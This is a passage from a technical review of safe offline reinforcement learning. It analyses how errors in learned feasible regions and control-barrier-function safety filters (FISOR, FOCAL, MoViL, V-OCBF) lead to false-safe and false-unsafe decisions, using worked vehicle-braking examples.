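The denominator is positive, so the state passes as feasible exactly when ρ ≤ (1 − γ) / (γM). For M = 25, this limit is 0.01 / 24.75, or about 0.04% per step. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − 0.000404)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 33%. The expectile doesn't affect this result because every action carries the same risk.

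| At γ = 0.99 | M = 25 | M = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest inevitable violation that passes as feasible | 325 steps ahead | 69 steps ahead |
| Largest one-off crash probability that passes | 3.9% | 50.5% |
| Largest constant risk per step that passes | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Chance of a violation in 1,000 steps at that constant risk | 33% | over 99.9% |

All of these are false-safe errors, and more data would not remove them. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that FISOR can have difficulty with disturbances and probabilistic constraints. The zero-sum form of reachability avoids the problem by assuming the worst disturbance rather than the average one, but it needs the disturbance as a separate input. FISOR's training data contain only states, actions, rewards and costs, so a gust of wind or another driver's sudden braking appears only as an unexplained difference between next states.

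### The constraint holds only where there are data

The lemma requires safe actions at every state the policy visits. Training can impose that requirement only on states in the dataset. In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues state the extra assumption that closes the gap:

d^π(s) / d^D(s) ≤ C for every state s,

where d^π(s) is how often the learned policy visits s, d^D(s) is how often s appears in the data, and C is some fixed number. If the assumption holds and the policy chooses unsafe actions at a fraction ε of the dataset's states, it does so at no more than Cε of the states it visits itself. With C = 10 and ε = 0.1%, that is at most 1%. If the policy reaches a state that the data lack entirely, no finite C exists and the bound is empty.

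FISOR limits how far its action probabilities may depart from the behaviour policy's, but these departures multiply along a trajectory. Suppose that, at some state, one action makes up 1% of the recorded actions and has the maximum weight of 100, while the rest have a weight of 1. After reweighting, the learned policy chooses the rare action about half of the time. If reaching a later state takes five such choices in a row, the learned policy reaches it in about 3% of attempts, and the behaviour policy reaches it once in ten billion. The dataset would almost certainly contain no example of that state.

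Where the data give poor coverage, the network extrapolates and can wrongly judge a state to be safe or unsafe. The policy avoids actions that look infeasible and moves towards states that look both feasible and rewarding, so it runs into false-safe errors more often than their share of the state space would suggest. Zheng and colleagues say FISOR still commits violations on some tasks for two likely reasons, which are poor coverage and the fact that offline data yield only near-optimal values.

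Some evidence on coverage comes from Keswani and colleagues, who retrained FISOR on random subsets of the benchmark data. On a task in which a simulated four-legged robot runs along a corridor, FISOR's normalised cost rose from 0.03 with all the data to 0.22 with half and 0.67 with a quarter. On a speed-limited running task, it stayed at zero for every subset. They also trained their own method, FOCAL, on only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest costs. For a hopping robot with a speed limit, violations stayed at zero but normalised reward fell from 0.83 to 0.27. This caution could come from a lack of examples near the boundary, or from the low-cost trajectories themselves, which are presumably slower on that task.

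### Wrong labels spread backwards

The training target for Q_h contains V_h at the next state, which is also an estimate. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. If the value at one state is wrong, the target is wrong at every state that leads to it.

In the worst case, fitting errors grow a hundredfold when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Suppose every fitted value misses its target by at most ε, and let e be the largest resulting error at any state. This error is at most the fitting error at that state plus γ times the error at the next state. Hence e ≤ ε + γe, or e ≤ ε / (1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. A fitting error of 0.01 could thus grow to 1, the distance between the safest possible value, −1, and the boundary at zero. Errors of mixed sign partly cancel in practice, so the actual error should be smaller than this limit.

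False-safe labels propagate further back than false-unsafe ones. Suppose a corridor ends in an unavoidable crash, but the network wrongly gives the state at its far end a value of −1. The target one step earlier is then −0.01 + 0.99 × (−1) = −1, and the same calculation applies at every earlier state, so the error reaches the entrance without fading. A false-unsafe value of 25 at the end of a harmless corridor would fade, although it would take 325 steps to change sign.

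The difference grows at junctions. V_h approximates a minimum over actions, so in the ideal recursion a single action that leads to a false-safe state can make an infeasible state look feasible. A false-unsafe label matters there only if no other safe action remains. The expectile weakens both effects, because at the published settings nearly three quarters of the recorded actions must look safe for the state to look feasible. Raising τ lowers that share, so fewer false-safe actions are enough to make the estimate wrong.

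Keswani and colleagues measured the combined effect of these errors in FOCAL, which learns Q_h almost exactly as FISOR does. They recorded whether Q_h had classed each executed action as feasible, then checked whether a violation occurred later in the episode. On three tasks with violations, Q_h had classed the action as feasible in 12.5%, 22.1% and 25.7% of the steps that preceded a violation. These figures probably overstate the false-safe rate, because a truly feasible action is still counted as an error if a later mistake by the policy leads to a violation.

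False-unsafe errors are easier to count, because a safe continuation is direct evidence that the action was feasible. Among steps that were not followed by a violation, between 9% and 32% had an action classed as infeasible. FOCAL executes such an action only when all sixteen of its candidates fail the test, so false-unsafe errors are common even at states that the policy handles safely.

### The policy does not follow the values exactly

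Even if the values are exact, fitting a policy to them can introduce errors. FISOR's fitted policy can generate actions that had zero weight in training, because a smooth distribution doesn't drop abruptly to zero at the edge of the permitted set.

Suppose the permitted steering angles are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and all angles above 0 are forbidden. A bell curve with the same mean (−0.5) and standard deviation (0.29) puts 4.2% of its probability on forbidden angles. FISOR's diffusion model can fit a sharp edge far better than a bell curve can, but not perfectly.

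FISOR chooses the candidate with the lowest Q_h out of sixteen, which removes most of this leak if Q_h is correct. With the bell curve, the chance that all sixteen are forbidden is negligible. However, at least one forbidden candidate appears in 49% of draws, and if Q_h underestimates its hazard, FISOR may select it even when the other fifteen are safe. A leak in the policy and a false-safe error in Q_h are therefore more dangerous when they occur together.

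The exponential weights add a further error, which Keswani and colleagues designed FOCAL to avoid. FOCAL replaces the diffusion model with a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a recorded action into a short code and a decoder turns the code and the state back into an action. If â is the decoded action and a the recorded one, FOCAL minimises

- ‖a − â‖² − λ_r · Q_r(s, â) where both V_h(s) and Q_h(s, a) are zero or below;
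- ‖a − â‖² + λ_h · Q_h(s, â) where both are positive.

The first term keeps the output near the data. The second moves it towards higher reward or lower hazard, with λ_r or λ_h controlling the step size. FOCAL also adds a standard penalty that keeps the codes close to a normal distribution, so that at run time it can draw a code at random and decode it.

Their Theorem 1 compares how errors in the values affect the two kinds of training update. For weighted regression with weight exp(αA), suppose the learned advantage differs from the true one by a normally distributed error with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The weight is then wrong by the factor exp(α × error), whose mean and variance follow from a standard formula. Relative to the square of the error-free update, the variance of the actual update is

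exp(2αμ + α²σ²) · [exp(α²σ²) − 1].

The variance of FOCAL's update is at most λ² · F · σ̄², where σ̄² is the error variance of the value estimate, averaged over the policy's actions, and F measures how strongly the action distribution responds to the network's parameters. An error that is the same for all actions has no effect on FOCAL, because only differences between actions affect the update's direction.

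Putting FISOR's two settings, α₁ = 3 and α₂ = 5, into the formula with μ = 0 gives:

| Standard deviation of the error | Relative variance, α = 3 | Relative variance, α = 5 | FOCAL's bound, as a multiple of its first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 4.7 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 13.6 | 2,926 | 16 |

Only the growth down each column can be compared, because the last column has different units and F may be large. The theorem also assumes weights without a cap. An error of 0.4 is small on a hazard scale from −1 to 25, so uncapped weights would be close to useless at infeasible states, and FISOR must depend heavily on its caps. Keswani and colleagues therefore tested a version of FOCAL that used exponential weights with FISOR's caps. On two tasks, its cost fluctuated more during training and exceeded the limit several times, while the standard version's cost stayed below it.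 This is consistent with the direction of the theorem, but two tasks are weak evidence for a general claim.

FOCAL can also introduce errors when it extracts the policy. In the feasible branch it follows the reward estimate without any hazard term, so its training target may leave the region that is feasible according to Q_h. Keswani and colleagues show that Q_h at the target is at most λ_r · L_r · L_h / 2, where L_r and L_h are the steepest slopes of the reward and hazard estimates. This bound is positive, so it doesn't rule out infeasible targets. It is also likely to be loose, because a hazard estimate that jumps from −1 to nearly 25 has a very large L_h. The bound doesn't cover the actions that FOCAL generates at run time.

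FOCAL also discards recorded actions that have a Q_h of zero or below at a state where V_h is positive. This combination is normal for expectile estimates, although Keswani and colleagues regard it as a contradiction, which it would be for exact values. In the earlier example, half of the actions at a state were safe, V_h was 1.6, and the safe actions had a Q_h of −1 even with no fitting error. At that state, FOCAL would drop the safe actions and train the policy on the unsafe ones while nudging it towards lower hazard, whereas FISOR would imitate only the safe ones. On the one task where Keswani and colleagues measured it, fewer than 5% of transitions had this combination, and keeping or discarding them made little difference.

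### Small errors add up over an episode

A hard constraint makes an episode a failure after a single violation, so error rates that look negligible per step may not be negligible per episode. Suppose a policy has a 0.01% chance at each step of leaving the feasible region, after which a violation is inevitable. Over 500 steps the chance of leaving at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰ = 4.9%.

If each step has a 0.01% chance of an error that makes the episode fail, and the steps are independent, 9.5% of 1,000-step episodes fail. Fewer fail if the errors cluster in a few difficult episodes. For 500-step episodes, the share that fail cannot exceed 500 × 0.01%, or 5%, even if the steps are not independent.

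The same formula can convert an episode's safety rate into a failure chance per step, and by that measure FISOR and V-OCBF differ little in the simulated vehicle task. If an episode lasted 500 steps, their safety rates of 95.78% and 98.28% would correspond to failure chances of about 0.009% and 0.003% per step. A region that is right for 99.9% of states could easily produce either failure chance, depending on which states it gets wrong. To keep 99.9% of such episodes safe, a policy would need a failure chance of about 0.0002% per step.

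### Learning a shrinking set instead of a value

Wang and Zhang's Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL) does without a discounted hazard value when it learns the region. It starts from K₀, the set of all states that satisfy the rule now, and repeatedly removes states:

K_{k+1} = the states in K_k from which some action leads back into K_k with probability 1.

The set K_k contains the states from which a policy can avoid violations for the next k steps. If the car starts 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s and brakes fully, with decisions every 0.1 seconds, it is still just short of the wall after 11 steps but past it after 12. Its starting state therefore belongs to K₁₁, and the recursion removes it at K₁₂. Wang and Zhang prove that the sets shrink to the exact feasible region, provided that K₀ is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the transition probabilities vary continuously.

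To learn the sets from data, MoViL labels each recorded transition 1 if it involved no violation and ended in the previous set, and 0 otherwise. A network then estimates p̂_k(s), the probability of a label of 1 at state s. In a deterministic system, this is the share of the behaviour policy's actions that lead into the previous set. The state stays in the set if p̂_k(s) is at least p_min, which Wang and Zhang set to 0.1. The labels are 0 or 1 however far away a violation is, so the signal doesn't weaken with distance.

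In MoViL, the number of rounds limits the horizon instead. In the benchmark experiments it ran for 20 to 100 rounds, stopping when the share of held-out states that passed had settled. Even without learning errors, any state whose inevitable violation is more than 100 steps away remains in the set after 100 rounds. These false-safe errors occur at a shorter distance than FISOR's 324 steps, although the stopping rule gives some assurance that few such states remain.

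Each set is a subset of the one before it, so a state that the network wrongly removes can never return. Its removal can also cause others, because actions that lead to it now have the label 0, which may push its predecessors below p_min in the next round, and theirs in the round after. A state that the network wrongly keeps is tested again every round. Wang and Zhang therefore take more care to avoid removing feasible states. If at least k safe transitions follow a state in its own recording, that state stays in the k-th set whatever the network's estimate. In a deterministic system the recording proves that k safe steps were possible, but in a random one those steps may have been safe only by luck.

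Without this protection, MoViL's average cost on eight benchmark tasks rose and its reward fell. This suggests that false-unsafe errors can harm safety as well as reward, perhaps because MoViL's run-time check rejects safe actions and uses a cruder fallback.

Wang and Zhang's Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the learned sets are sound despite estimation errors. It assumes deterministic transitions. Let C be a set of states that satisfy the rule, and suppose that at each of them the behaviour policy has a probability of at least α of staying in C without a violation. Let p̃_k(s) be the true probability that the network estimates, and suppose that in every round, at every state still in the set,

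p̃_k(s) − ε₋ ≤ p̂_k(s) ≤ p̃_k(s) + ε₊.

If ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋, then every learned set K̂_k satisfies

C ⊆ K̂_k ⊆ K_k.

The right-hand inclusion rules out false-safe errors relative to K_k. The left-hand inclusion means that MoViL keeps every state in C, which limits false-unsafe errors.

The proof uses induction over rounds, so we assume the inclusions held in the previous round. If a state does not belong in K_k, none of its actions leads into the previous learned set, so its true probability is zero. Its estimate is then at most ε₊, which is below p_min, so MoViL removes the state. If a state belongs to C, its true probability is at least α, so its estimate is at least α − ε₋ and MoViL keeps it.

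With p_min = 0.1, MoViL tolerates any network overestimate below 0.1. If the network underestimates by at most 0.05, MoViL keeps every set of states in which the behaviour policy preserves safety at least 15% of the time. It may lose states where the policy does so less often. As long as the conditions hold, errors don't build up from round to round, because the threshold converts every estimate to 0 or 1. FISOR has no such step, so its worst-case error can grow a hundredfold.

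The conditions are demanding. The error bounds must hold at every state in the current set, including states that the data barely cover, and high average accuracy doesn't guarantee this. The assumption of deterministic transitions matters even more. If every action has a 50% chance of causing a crash, no state is feasible, but half of the labels are 1, so the estimate is 0.5 and MoViL keeps every state. FISOR's averaging would reject such a system. MoViL's run-time check would too, since it requires an estimated success probability of 99% for each proposed action, but that check relies on a separate network whose errors Theorem 2 doesn't bound.

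## Theory: what an explicit safety filter does, and which errors it can repair

Tayal and colleagues attribute FISOR's lower safety rate to errors in the region and the lack of a filter. These causes are linked because a filter also needs an estimate of what is safe. With a correct estimate, the filter can correct a policy that proposes a dangerous action, but a wrong estimate makes it apply the wrong rule at every step. V-OCBF, the method Tayal and colleagues propose, builds its filter from a control barrier function, a standard tool of control theory, and learns that function in much the same way as FISOR learns V_h.

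### The barrier condition

A control barrier function B gives each state a number that is zero or above in the safe set and negative outside it. Its sign is therefore opposite to that of the feasibility value. For the car approaching a wall with 5 m/s² brakes, V_h is v²/10 − d, so the matching barrier function is

B = d − v²/10.

The car stays feasible as long as B never turns negative. One way to ensure this is to forbid B from ever falling, but then the car would have to brake fully at any distance from the wall. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a looser condition, which lets B fall quickly while it is large and more and more slowly as it nears zero. In its simplest form it reads

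dB/dt ≥ −κB,

where κ is a positive constant. Any trajectory that obeys it has B(t) ≥ B(0) · e^(−κt), so B can approach zero but cannot cross it.

For the car, d shrinks at the rate v and v changes at the rate a, the acceleration. Hence dB/dt = −v − va/5, and the condition becomes

a ≤ 5κB/v − 5.

At 12 metres and 10 m/s, B is 2. With κ = 1 the limit is 5 × 2/10 − 5 = −4, so the car must brake at 4 m/s² or harder. At 10 metres and the same speed, B is zero and the limit is −5, which the brakes can just deliver. The boundary of the feasible region suits a barrier because some available action always satisfies the condition there.

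The distance alone would not work as a barrier. With B = d, dB/dt is −v regardless of braking. At 8 metres and 10 m/s, the condition would require −10 ≥ −8, which no action could satisfy. The function has to account for future states, as V_h does, and the hard part of the method is finding one that does so within the limits of the brakes.

The constant κ determines how early the filter intervenes. With κ = 1, a car coasting at 10 m/s has to start braking 20 metres from the wall, although 10 metres would be enough. With κ = 5, it can coast until it is 12 metres away. A small κ adds a buffer inside the region but reduces performance somewhat. Tayal and colleagues use κ = 1.

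### Finding the nearest permitted action

A filter should leave a safe action alone and change an unsafe one as little as possible. Ames and colleagues express this as a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. V-OCBF's version is

minimise ‖a − a_ref‖², subject to dB/dt ≥ −κB,

where a_ref is the action that the policy proposes and a must lie within the actuators' limits. The method assumes control-affine dynamics, meaning that the state changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a. The action then enters dB/dt linearly, so the condition is a single linear inequality and a computer can solve the problem at every control step.

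If the actuator limits play no part, the answer has a formula. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, give it in a general form, which for equally weighted actions is

a = a_ref if η ≥ 0, and otherwise a = a_ref − η · w / ‖w‖².

η is dB/dt + κB under the proposed action, so when η is negative, its size is the amount by which the action violates the condition. The vector w gives the effect of each component of the action on dB/dt. If the policy proposes to coast at 12 metres and 10 m/s, then η = −10 + 2 = −8 and w = −v/5 = −2, which gives a = 0 − (−8)(−2)/4 = −4, as before.

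The result is safe if B is correct, but it may not be useful. For example, if a robot heads straight for a goal behind a round obstacle, the filter removes the part of its motion that points at the obstacle. If no sideways motion remains, the robot stops there permanently. Chen and colleagues report that filtering a controller that works well on its own can produce such resting points, as well as endless cycles and unbounded trajectories. They reduce the problem by optimising the controller and the filter's settings together, though only for linear systems with linear controllers.

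A harder problem arises when no available action satisfies the condition. If the learned boundary is v²/14 instead of v²/10, for example, the filter calls for 7 m/s² of braking at the boundary and the brakes can supply only 5. The quadratic program then has no solution. V-OCBF handles this with a slack variable δ, which relaxes the condition at a price:

minimise ‖a − a_ref‖² + λδ², subject to dB/dt + κB + δ ≥ 0.

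The slack guarantees a solution, but it also weakens the filter in states where an exact solution exists, because accepting a little slack always lets the filter stay closer to the proposed action. For the coasting car at 12 metres, λ = 10 gives 3.9 m/s² of braking instead of 4. The shortfall is larger where the action has little effect on B. At 1 m/s and 0.1 metres from the wall, the car needs full braking, but the same λ gives only 1.4 m/s² and the car hits the wall. A larger λ reduces the shortfall, and Tayal and colleagues penalise slack heavily.

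They report that the slack stayed close to zero throughout their experiments, and take this as a sign that the learned barrier respects the actuators' limits. It is weaker evidence that the barrier is in the right place, because some misplaced barriers also need no slack.

### How V-OCBF learns its barrier

V-OCBF starts from a safety function ℓ(s), which is −h(s) in the notation used so far: positive when the state is acceptable and negative when it is in violation. In continuous time, the barrier that matches the largest feasible region satisfies

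min{ max over a of dB/dt, ℓ(s) − B(s) } = 0.

At each state, then, either the best action can just hold B constant, or B equals the present safety margin. Tayal and colleagues turn this into a rule for recorded transitions in two steps. They replace dB/dt with the finite difference [B(s′) − B(s)]/Δt, where Δt is the length of a time step. They then multiply that term by Δt, which can't change whether the smaller of the two terms is zero. Adding B(s) to both terms gives

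B(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of B(s′) }.

This is the recursion for V_h with every sign reversed. It needs no equations of motion, because the next state s′ comes from the data.

The training target follows FISOR's closely:

target for B(s) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s) + γ · min{ ℓ(s), B(s′) }, with γ = 0.99.

As in FISOR, an expectile loss replaces the search over all actions, here by pulling B towards the safest of the recorded outcomes.

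In one respect the two methods differ. FISOR's expectile compares actions only after Q_h has averaged over their outcomes. V-OCBF has no action value and applies the expectile directly to the targets, so it can't distinguish a good action from a lucky one. Suppose ℓ is 1 at some state, and every action there leads to a state with B = 1 with probability p and to one with B = −1 otherwise. The targets are 1 and −0.98. The fitted B is zero or above when

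p · τ · 1 ≥ (1 − p) · (1 − τ) · 0.98.

At τ = 0.9 this holds for any p above about 10%, and at τ = 0.99 for any p above about 1%. V-OCBF would therefore class a state as safe even if nine in ten attempts from it end in a violation. With the same values of 1 and −1, FISOR's averaging rejects any gamble with more than about an even chance of a violation. Tayal and colleagues describe a τ close to 1 as brittle when disturbances can produce a misleadingly good next state, and they choose 0.9 for the benchmark tasks. The dynamics in their simulated vehicle task are deterministic, so this error can't occur there.

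The discounting error can make an unsafe state look safe. V-OCBF uses the same formula as FISOR with a graded safety function, the combination that moved the car's boundary from 10 metres to 9.3. The vehicle in V-OCBF's task drives at a constant 0.6 units per second, steers at up to 1 radian per second, and has to avoid a disc of radius 0.2. If it heads straight for the centre, it needs about 0.53 units of distance to turn away in time. From 0.45 units, even the sharpest turn takes it within 0.15 units of the centre, which is inside the disc. But with the task's time step of 0.01 seconds, the discounted recursion gives that state a B of about +0.02, even with perfect data, because the early, distant positions on the path outweigh the later overlap with the disc. In practice the recorded steering was random, which pulls the learned B down and may offset some of the error.

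The filter needs dB/dt, and B by itself doesn't provide that. So Tayal and colleagues also train a network to predict the next state from the recorded transitions, in the control-affine form

s′ = s + [ f(s) + g(s)a ] · Δt.

At run time, the filter multiplies the slope of B by this model's f and g to get the terms of the linear condition. The model is deliberately not used to train B, because a learner could then query it about actions outside the dataset, and wrong predictions for those actions would distort the barrier. But the quadratic program can still choose such actions at run time. It searches the whole range of the actuators and picks the permitted action nearest to the proposed one, whether or not the dataset contains that action in a similar state. The model's prediction for that action may therefore be an extrapolation.

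In the V-OCBF experiments, the proposed actions come from behaviour cloning, which imitates the dataset without regard to reward or safety, so safety depends almost entirely on the filter. FISOR builds safety into the policy and does much less at run time.

Tayal and colleagues prove that their recursion keeps the system in the safe set from one step to the next if the barrier and its rate of change are exact. They state that the learned barrier is not a formally verified certificate, and that function approximation, finite data and model error can all break the guarantee.

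### A filter with the wrong boundary

Suppose now that the learned barrier for the braking car is 1.5 metres too high everywhere:

B̂ = d + 1.5 − v²/10.

The filter keeps B̂ at zero or above, as designed. At the wall, where d is 0, this allows any speed with v²/10 ≤ 1.5, so the car can hit the wall at up to √15, or about 3.9 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s reaches the filter's boundary 8.5 metres from the wall, so full braking starts 1.5 metres too late.

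At 12 metres from the wall and 10 m/s, the faulty filter allows an acceleration of −3.25 m/s² instead of −4 m/s². If the policy always takes the highest acceleration allowed, the car hits the wall at about 3.0 m/s. This is below the maximum of 3.9 m/s because the buffer from κ = 1 makes the car slow down early. A larger κ would bring the impact speed closer to that maximum.

An overestimate of E metres allows the car to hit the wall at up to √(10E) m/s, which is 1 m/s for an error of 10 centimetres. An underestimate of 1.5 metres makes the car stop at least 1.5 metres short of the wall. The filter thus turns false-safe errors into violations and false-unsafe errors into lost reward.

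With this faulty barrier, the quadratic program requires no slack on the way to the wall, because the required braking is at most 5 m/s² as long as B̂ is zero or above, and the brakes can provide that. Monitoring the quadratic program for signs of trouble would therefore give no warning before the crash.

A wrong dynamics model can have the same effect as a wrong boundary. If the model's prediction of dB/dt is too high by a constant amount e, the filter checks dB/dt + e ≥ −κB. This is the same as

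dB/dt ≥ −κ(B + e/κ),

so the filter behaves as if B were e/κ higher than it is. With κ = 1, a model that underestimates the car's closing speed by 1.5 m/s leads to the same crash at up to 3.9 m/s, even if B is exact. Raising κ reduces the effect of model error but also removes the buffer. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, analyse how barrier conditions hold up when the real dynamics deviate from the assumed ones. They also give conditions under which the filtered action varies smoothly with the state. In the simulated vehicle task, replacing the learned model with the true equations raised V-OCBF's safety rate from 98.28% to 99.52%, so the model accounted for a good part of the remaining failures.

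A third source of error, specific to this type of filter, is that training fits the values of B but the filter uses its slope. A small error in the values can hide a large one in the slope. For example, adding a ripple of 0.05 · sin(40d) to the correct barrier for the car changes its values by at most 5 centimetres, but makes its slope with respect to distance, which should be 1, swing between −1 and 3. Where the slope is −1, B rises as the car gets closer to the wall. At such a point near 12 metres, with the car at 10 m/s, the filter would allow the car to accelerate at up to 6 m/s², where the correct limit is −4 m/s². The ripple repeats every 16 centimetres, so the errors would partly cancel as the car moves, and a trained network may be much smoother than this. Even so, a low training error for B is weak evidence that its slope is accurate. FISOR avoids this problem because it compares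 values of Q_h and never differentiates them.

A filter can repair the errors that arise when FISOR turns its values into a policy. If the boundary is correct, the filter would catch each forbidden action when the policy proposes it. It would also do this after the policy has drifted into a state with few recorded actions, as long as B is still accurate there. That is doubtful, because B comes from the same recordings and tends to be least reliable in such states.

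### How strictly each method enforces safety at run time

Safe offline methods differ in how they handle forbidden actions after training. The weakest approach is to remove these actions from the training data and rely on the policy not to generate them. FISOR does this by giving them zero weight, but it also chooses the action with the lowest Q_h from sixteen candidates.

This choice already acts as a partial filter, because the executed action has a Q_h of zero or below whenever at least one candidate does. It fails when all sixteen candidates are forbidden. The chance of that is 0.0015% if half of the actions the policy generates are permitted, 19% if a tenth are, and 85% if one in a hundred is. A quadratic program searches the whole action range, so it would find a permitted action in all three cases, provided that one exists and the program's barrier and model are correct.

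MoViL, the method that learns a shrinking series of sets, adds a probability threshold for actions. After the last round, Wang and Zhang train two networks to predict the probability that taking a given action in a given state involves no violation and ends in the learned set. They certify an action if the lower of the two predictions is at least 0.99. The proposed action comes from a policy trained to imitate the 20% of trajectories with the highest return among those with a total cost of at most 10. If the proposed action is certified, MoViL executes it unchanged.

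If the proposed action fails the safety check, MoViL adds noise to it to create nine variations, then executes whichever of the ten candidates has the lowest predicted future cost. A separate network predicts this cost, assuming that the agent follows the behaviour policy after taking the action. MoViL does not apply the safety check to the action it chooses. Because the two networks estimate different quantities, it may execute an action that would fail the check even when another candidate would pass. Keswani and colleagues' FOCAL avoids this mismatch by using the same Q_h to discard candidates and to pick a fallback.

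The pass mark also has different meanings in deterministic and random systems. In a deterministic system, the true probability for each action is 0 or 1, so a pass mark of 0.99 sets only the confidence required. Where outcomes are random, an action can pass with a real 1% chance of failure. If every step carried that risk, only 0.7% of 500-step episodes would have no failures.

Wang and Zhang tested MoViL's certification step on eight simulated robot tasks by changing only how the method selects actions. Executing the imitation policy's action unchecked gave the highest reward, but the average cost came close to the limit. Always executing the candidate with the lowest predicted cost reduced the cost but lost much of the reward. The full method, which intervenes only after a failed check, had the lowest cost of the three. A run-time check can therefore improve safety without changing the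 policy, and here it worked better as an occasional correction than as a constant preference for the action predicted to be safest. FISOR applies such a constant preference, but it ranks actions by Q_h rather than by expected cost, so this result may not apply to it.

| Design | Test of the executed action | If no action passes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero training weight (first part of FISOR) | None | Does not apply |
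| Safest candidate (second part of FISOR) | Lowest Q_h among 16 candidates | Executes the lowest anyway |
| Certification (MoViL) | Estimated success probability of at least 99% | Executes the candidate with the lowest predicted cost |
| Quadratic program (V-OCBF) | dB/dt ≥ −κB, over the whole action range | Relaxes the condition with slack |

Each of these designs must output an action. V-OCBF's is the strictest because it corrects the action by the amount needed to satisfy a condition. That condition is also tighter than a test of whether the next state is feasible. At 12 metres and 10 m/s, coasting for a tenth of a second takes the car to 11 metres, which is still feasible, so Q_h is below zero and FISOR's test would accept coasting. V-OCBF with κ = 1 would require braking at 4 m/s².

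Tayal and colleagues write that FISOR lacks explicit safety filtering. This is accurate only in the sense that FISOR enforces no constraint at run time, though it does check Q_h before it acts. Their claim that FISOR relies on soft constraints is harder to defend, because Zheng and colleagues formulate it with a hard constraint. Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), who also co-wrote V-OCBF, later classified the two methods differently. In *EpiFlow*, they place both among approaches that "typically operate as safety filters" and often sacrifice performance.

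FISOR and V-OCBF differ in their policies, how they fit the region and their use of a dynamics model, as well as in the run-time filter. Comparing their safety rates therefore can't by itself show what the filter contributed.

### When a filter costs no performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not lower the reward a learner can eventually reach. This answers, in theory, the complaint that filters sacrifice performance. The result concerns online learning, in which the filter is active during both training and use.

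They define a perfect filter by two properties. Let Ω be the largest set of acceptable states in which some policy can stay forever with certainty, which is the feasible region in the terms used here. In every state of Ω, the filter

- always outputs an action that keeps the system in Ω, whatever the policy proposes;
- leaves the proposed action unchanged if that action already keeps the system in Ω.

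The first property makes the filter valid and the second makes it as permissive as possible. The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in Ω, rewards are bounded, and neither the system nor the filter changes over time.

The proof rests on a simple observation. When the policy can propose any action, the actions that come out of the filter are exactly the safe ones, A_safe(s). The best value that a learner can achieve with the filter in place therefore satisfies the same Bellman equation as the best value among safe policies:

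V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of [ r(s, a) + γ · average of V(s′) ].

That equation has only one solution, so the two values are equal. A policy whose reward is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe policy's reward, as long as the same filter stays in place. The learner needs no information about safety, because it treats the filter as part of the environment.

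V-OCBF does not meet these conditions. With κ = 1, its filter changes actions that would have kept the car feasible, so it lacks the second property. Its behaviour-cloning policy also learns without the filter, so it can't adapt and may keep proposing actions that the filter overrides. Oh and colleagues mention this as a known cause of jerky, inefficient behaviour. Both problems can reduce reward even when the barrier is exact.

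The theorem also helps distinguish two kinds of error in a learned region. If the region is too small but some policy can still stay in it forever, the same proof applies with the smaller set in place of Ω. The filter is then safe, and the learner reaches the best reward available inside that set, so false-unsafe errors of this kind can reduce reward but not safety. If the region contains an infeasible state, but all its states currently satisfy the rule, every path from the infeasible state must eventually break the rule and therefore leave the region. Some state along the path then has no action that is certain to keep the system inside, so no valid filter can exist for that region.

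Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car with 40 or 72 observed quantities, depending on the task. In one task the car had to reach a goal without touching pillars or walls, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside a square. Both filters used a learned safety value function and a learned fallback policy for avoiding failure, but they checked proposed actions differently. The first compared the learned value with a threshold, which the researchers chose by trying several. The second simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car reached a safe stop.

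Over five training runs per task, the simulation-based filter had no violations. The value-based filter had some, which Oh and colleagues attribute to approximation error, but fewer than two learners without a filter. Both filters matched or exceeded those learners' final reward. Because both filters used the same kind of learned safety policy, the remaining violations came from relying on the learned value instead of checking where the action led. V-OCBF's filter also relies on a learned value. The simulation-based filter needs an accurate simulator, which an offline learner would have to replace with a model trained on the same limited recordings. That model's errors would accumulate over the 100 steps.

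## Experiments on small systems where the true safe region can be computed

For a system with three or four state variables, researchers can compute the true feasible region from the equations of motion and check a learned region against it. Zheng and colleagues, Tayal and colleagues, and Wang and Zhang all tested simulated vehicles with this few state variables. Only Wang and Zhang counted false-safe and false-unsafe errors separately, and their counts fit poorly with the idea that errors in the learned region explain FISOR's lower safety rate.

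### FISOR's two hazards

Zheng and colleagues first tried FISOR on a vehicle that has to reach a goal without entering either of two round hazards. The state is the vehicle's position, speed and heading, and the actions change its speed and heading. The reward at each step is how much closer the vehicle gets to the goal. The violation function h is the hazard radius minus the distance to the nearer hazard's centre, so it is positive inside a hazard. Of the 100,000 recorded transitions, half came from a converged online learning algorithm and half from an untrained policy.

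To find the true region, they simulated what they took to be the safest manoeuvre from each state, braking fully while steering as hard as possible away from the hazards. If the vehicle didn't collide, they counted the state as feasible. Every state counted this way is feasible, but the resulting region may be slightly too small, because this manoeuvre can fail where another would succeed. Between two hazards, for example, a vehicle might hit one while steering away from the other, when braking in a straight line would have avoided both.

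Zheng and colleagues then drew two learned regions next to the reference. One contained the states with V_h ≤ 0, and the other those whose estimated total cost was at most 0.001. The first looked close to the reference, while the second left out large feasible areas. They made the comparison by eye and gave no error rates. The comparison supports using V_h rather than total cost, but it doesn't show how far FISOR's boundary was from the true one, or on which side.

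In the plotted trajectories, vehicles that started in states classed as infeasible first left the infeasible region and then drove safely to the goal. Any vehicle that did so without touching a hazard must have started in a feasible state, so classing that state as infeasible was a false-unsafe error.

### V-OCBF's vehicle

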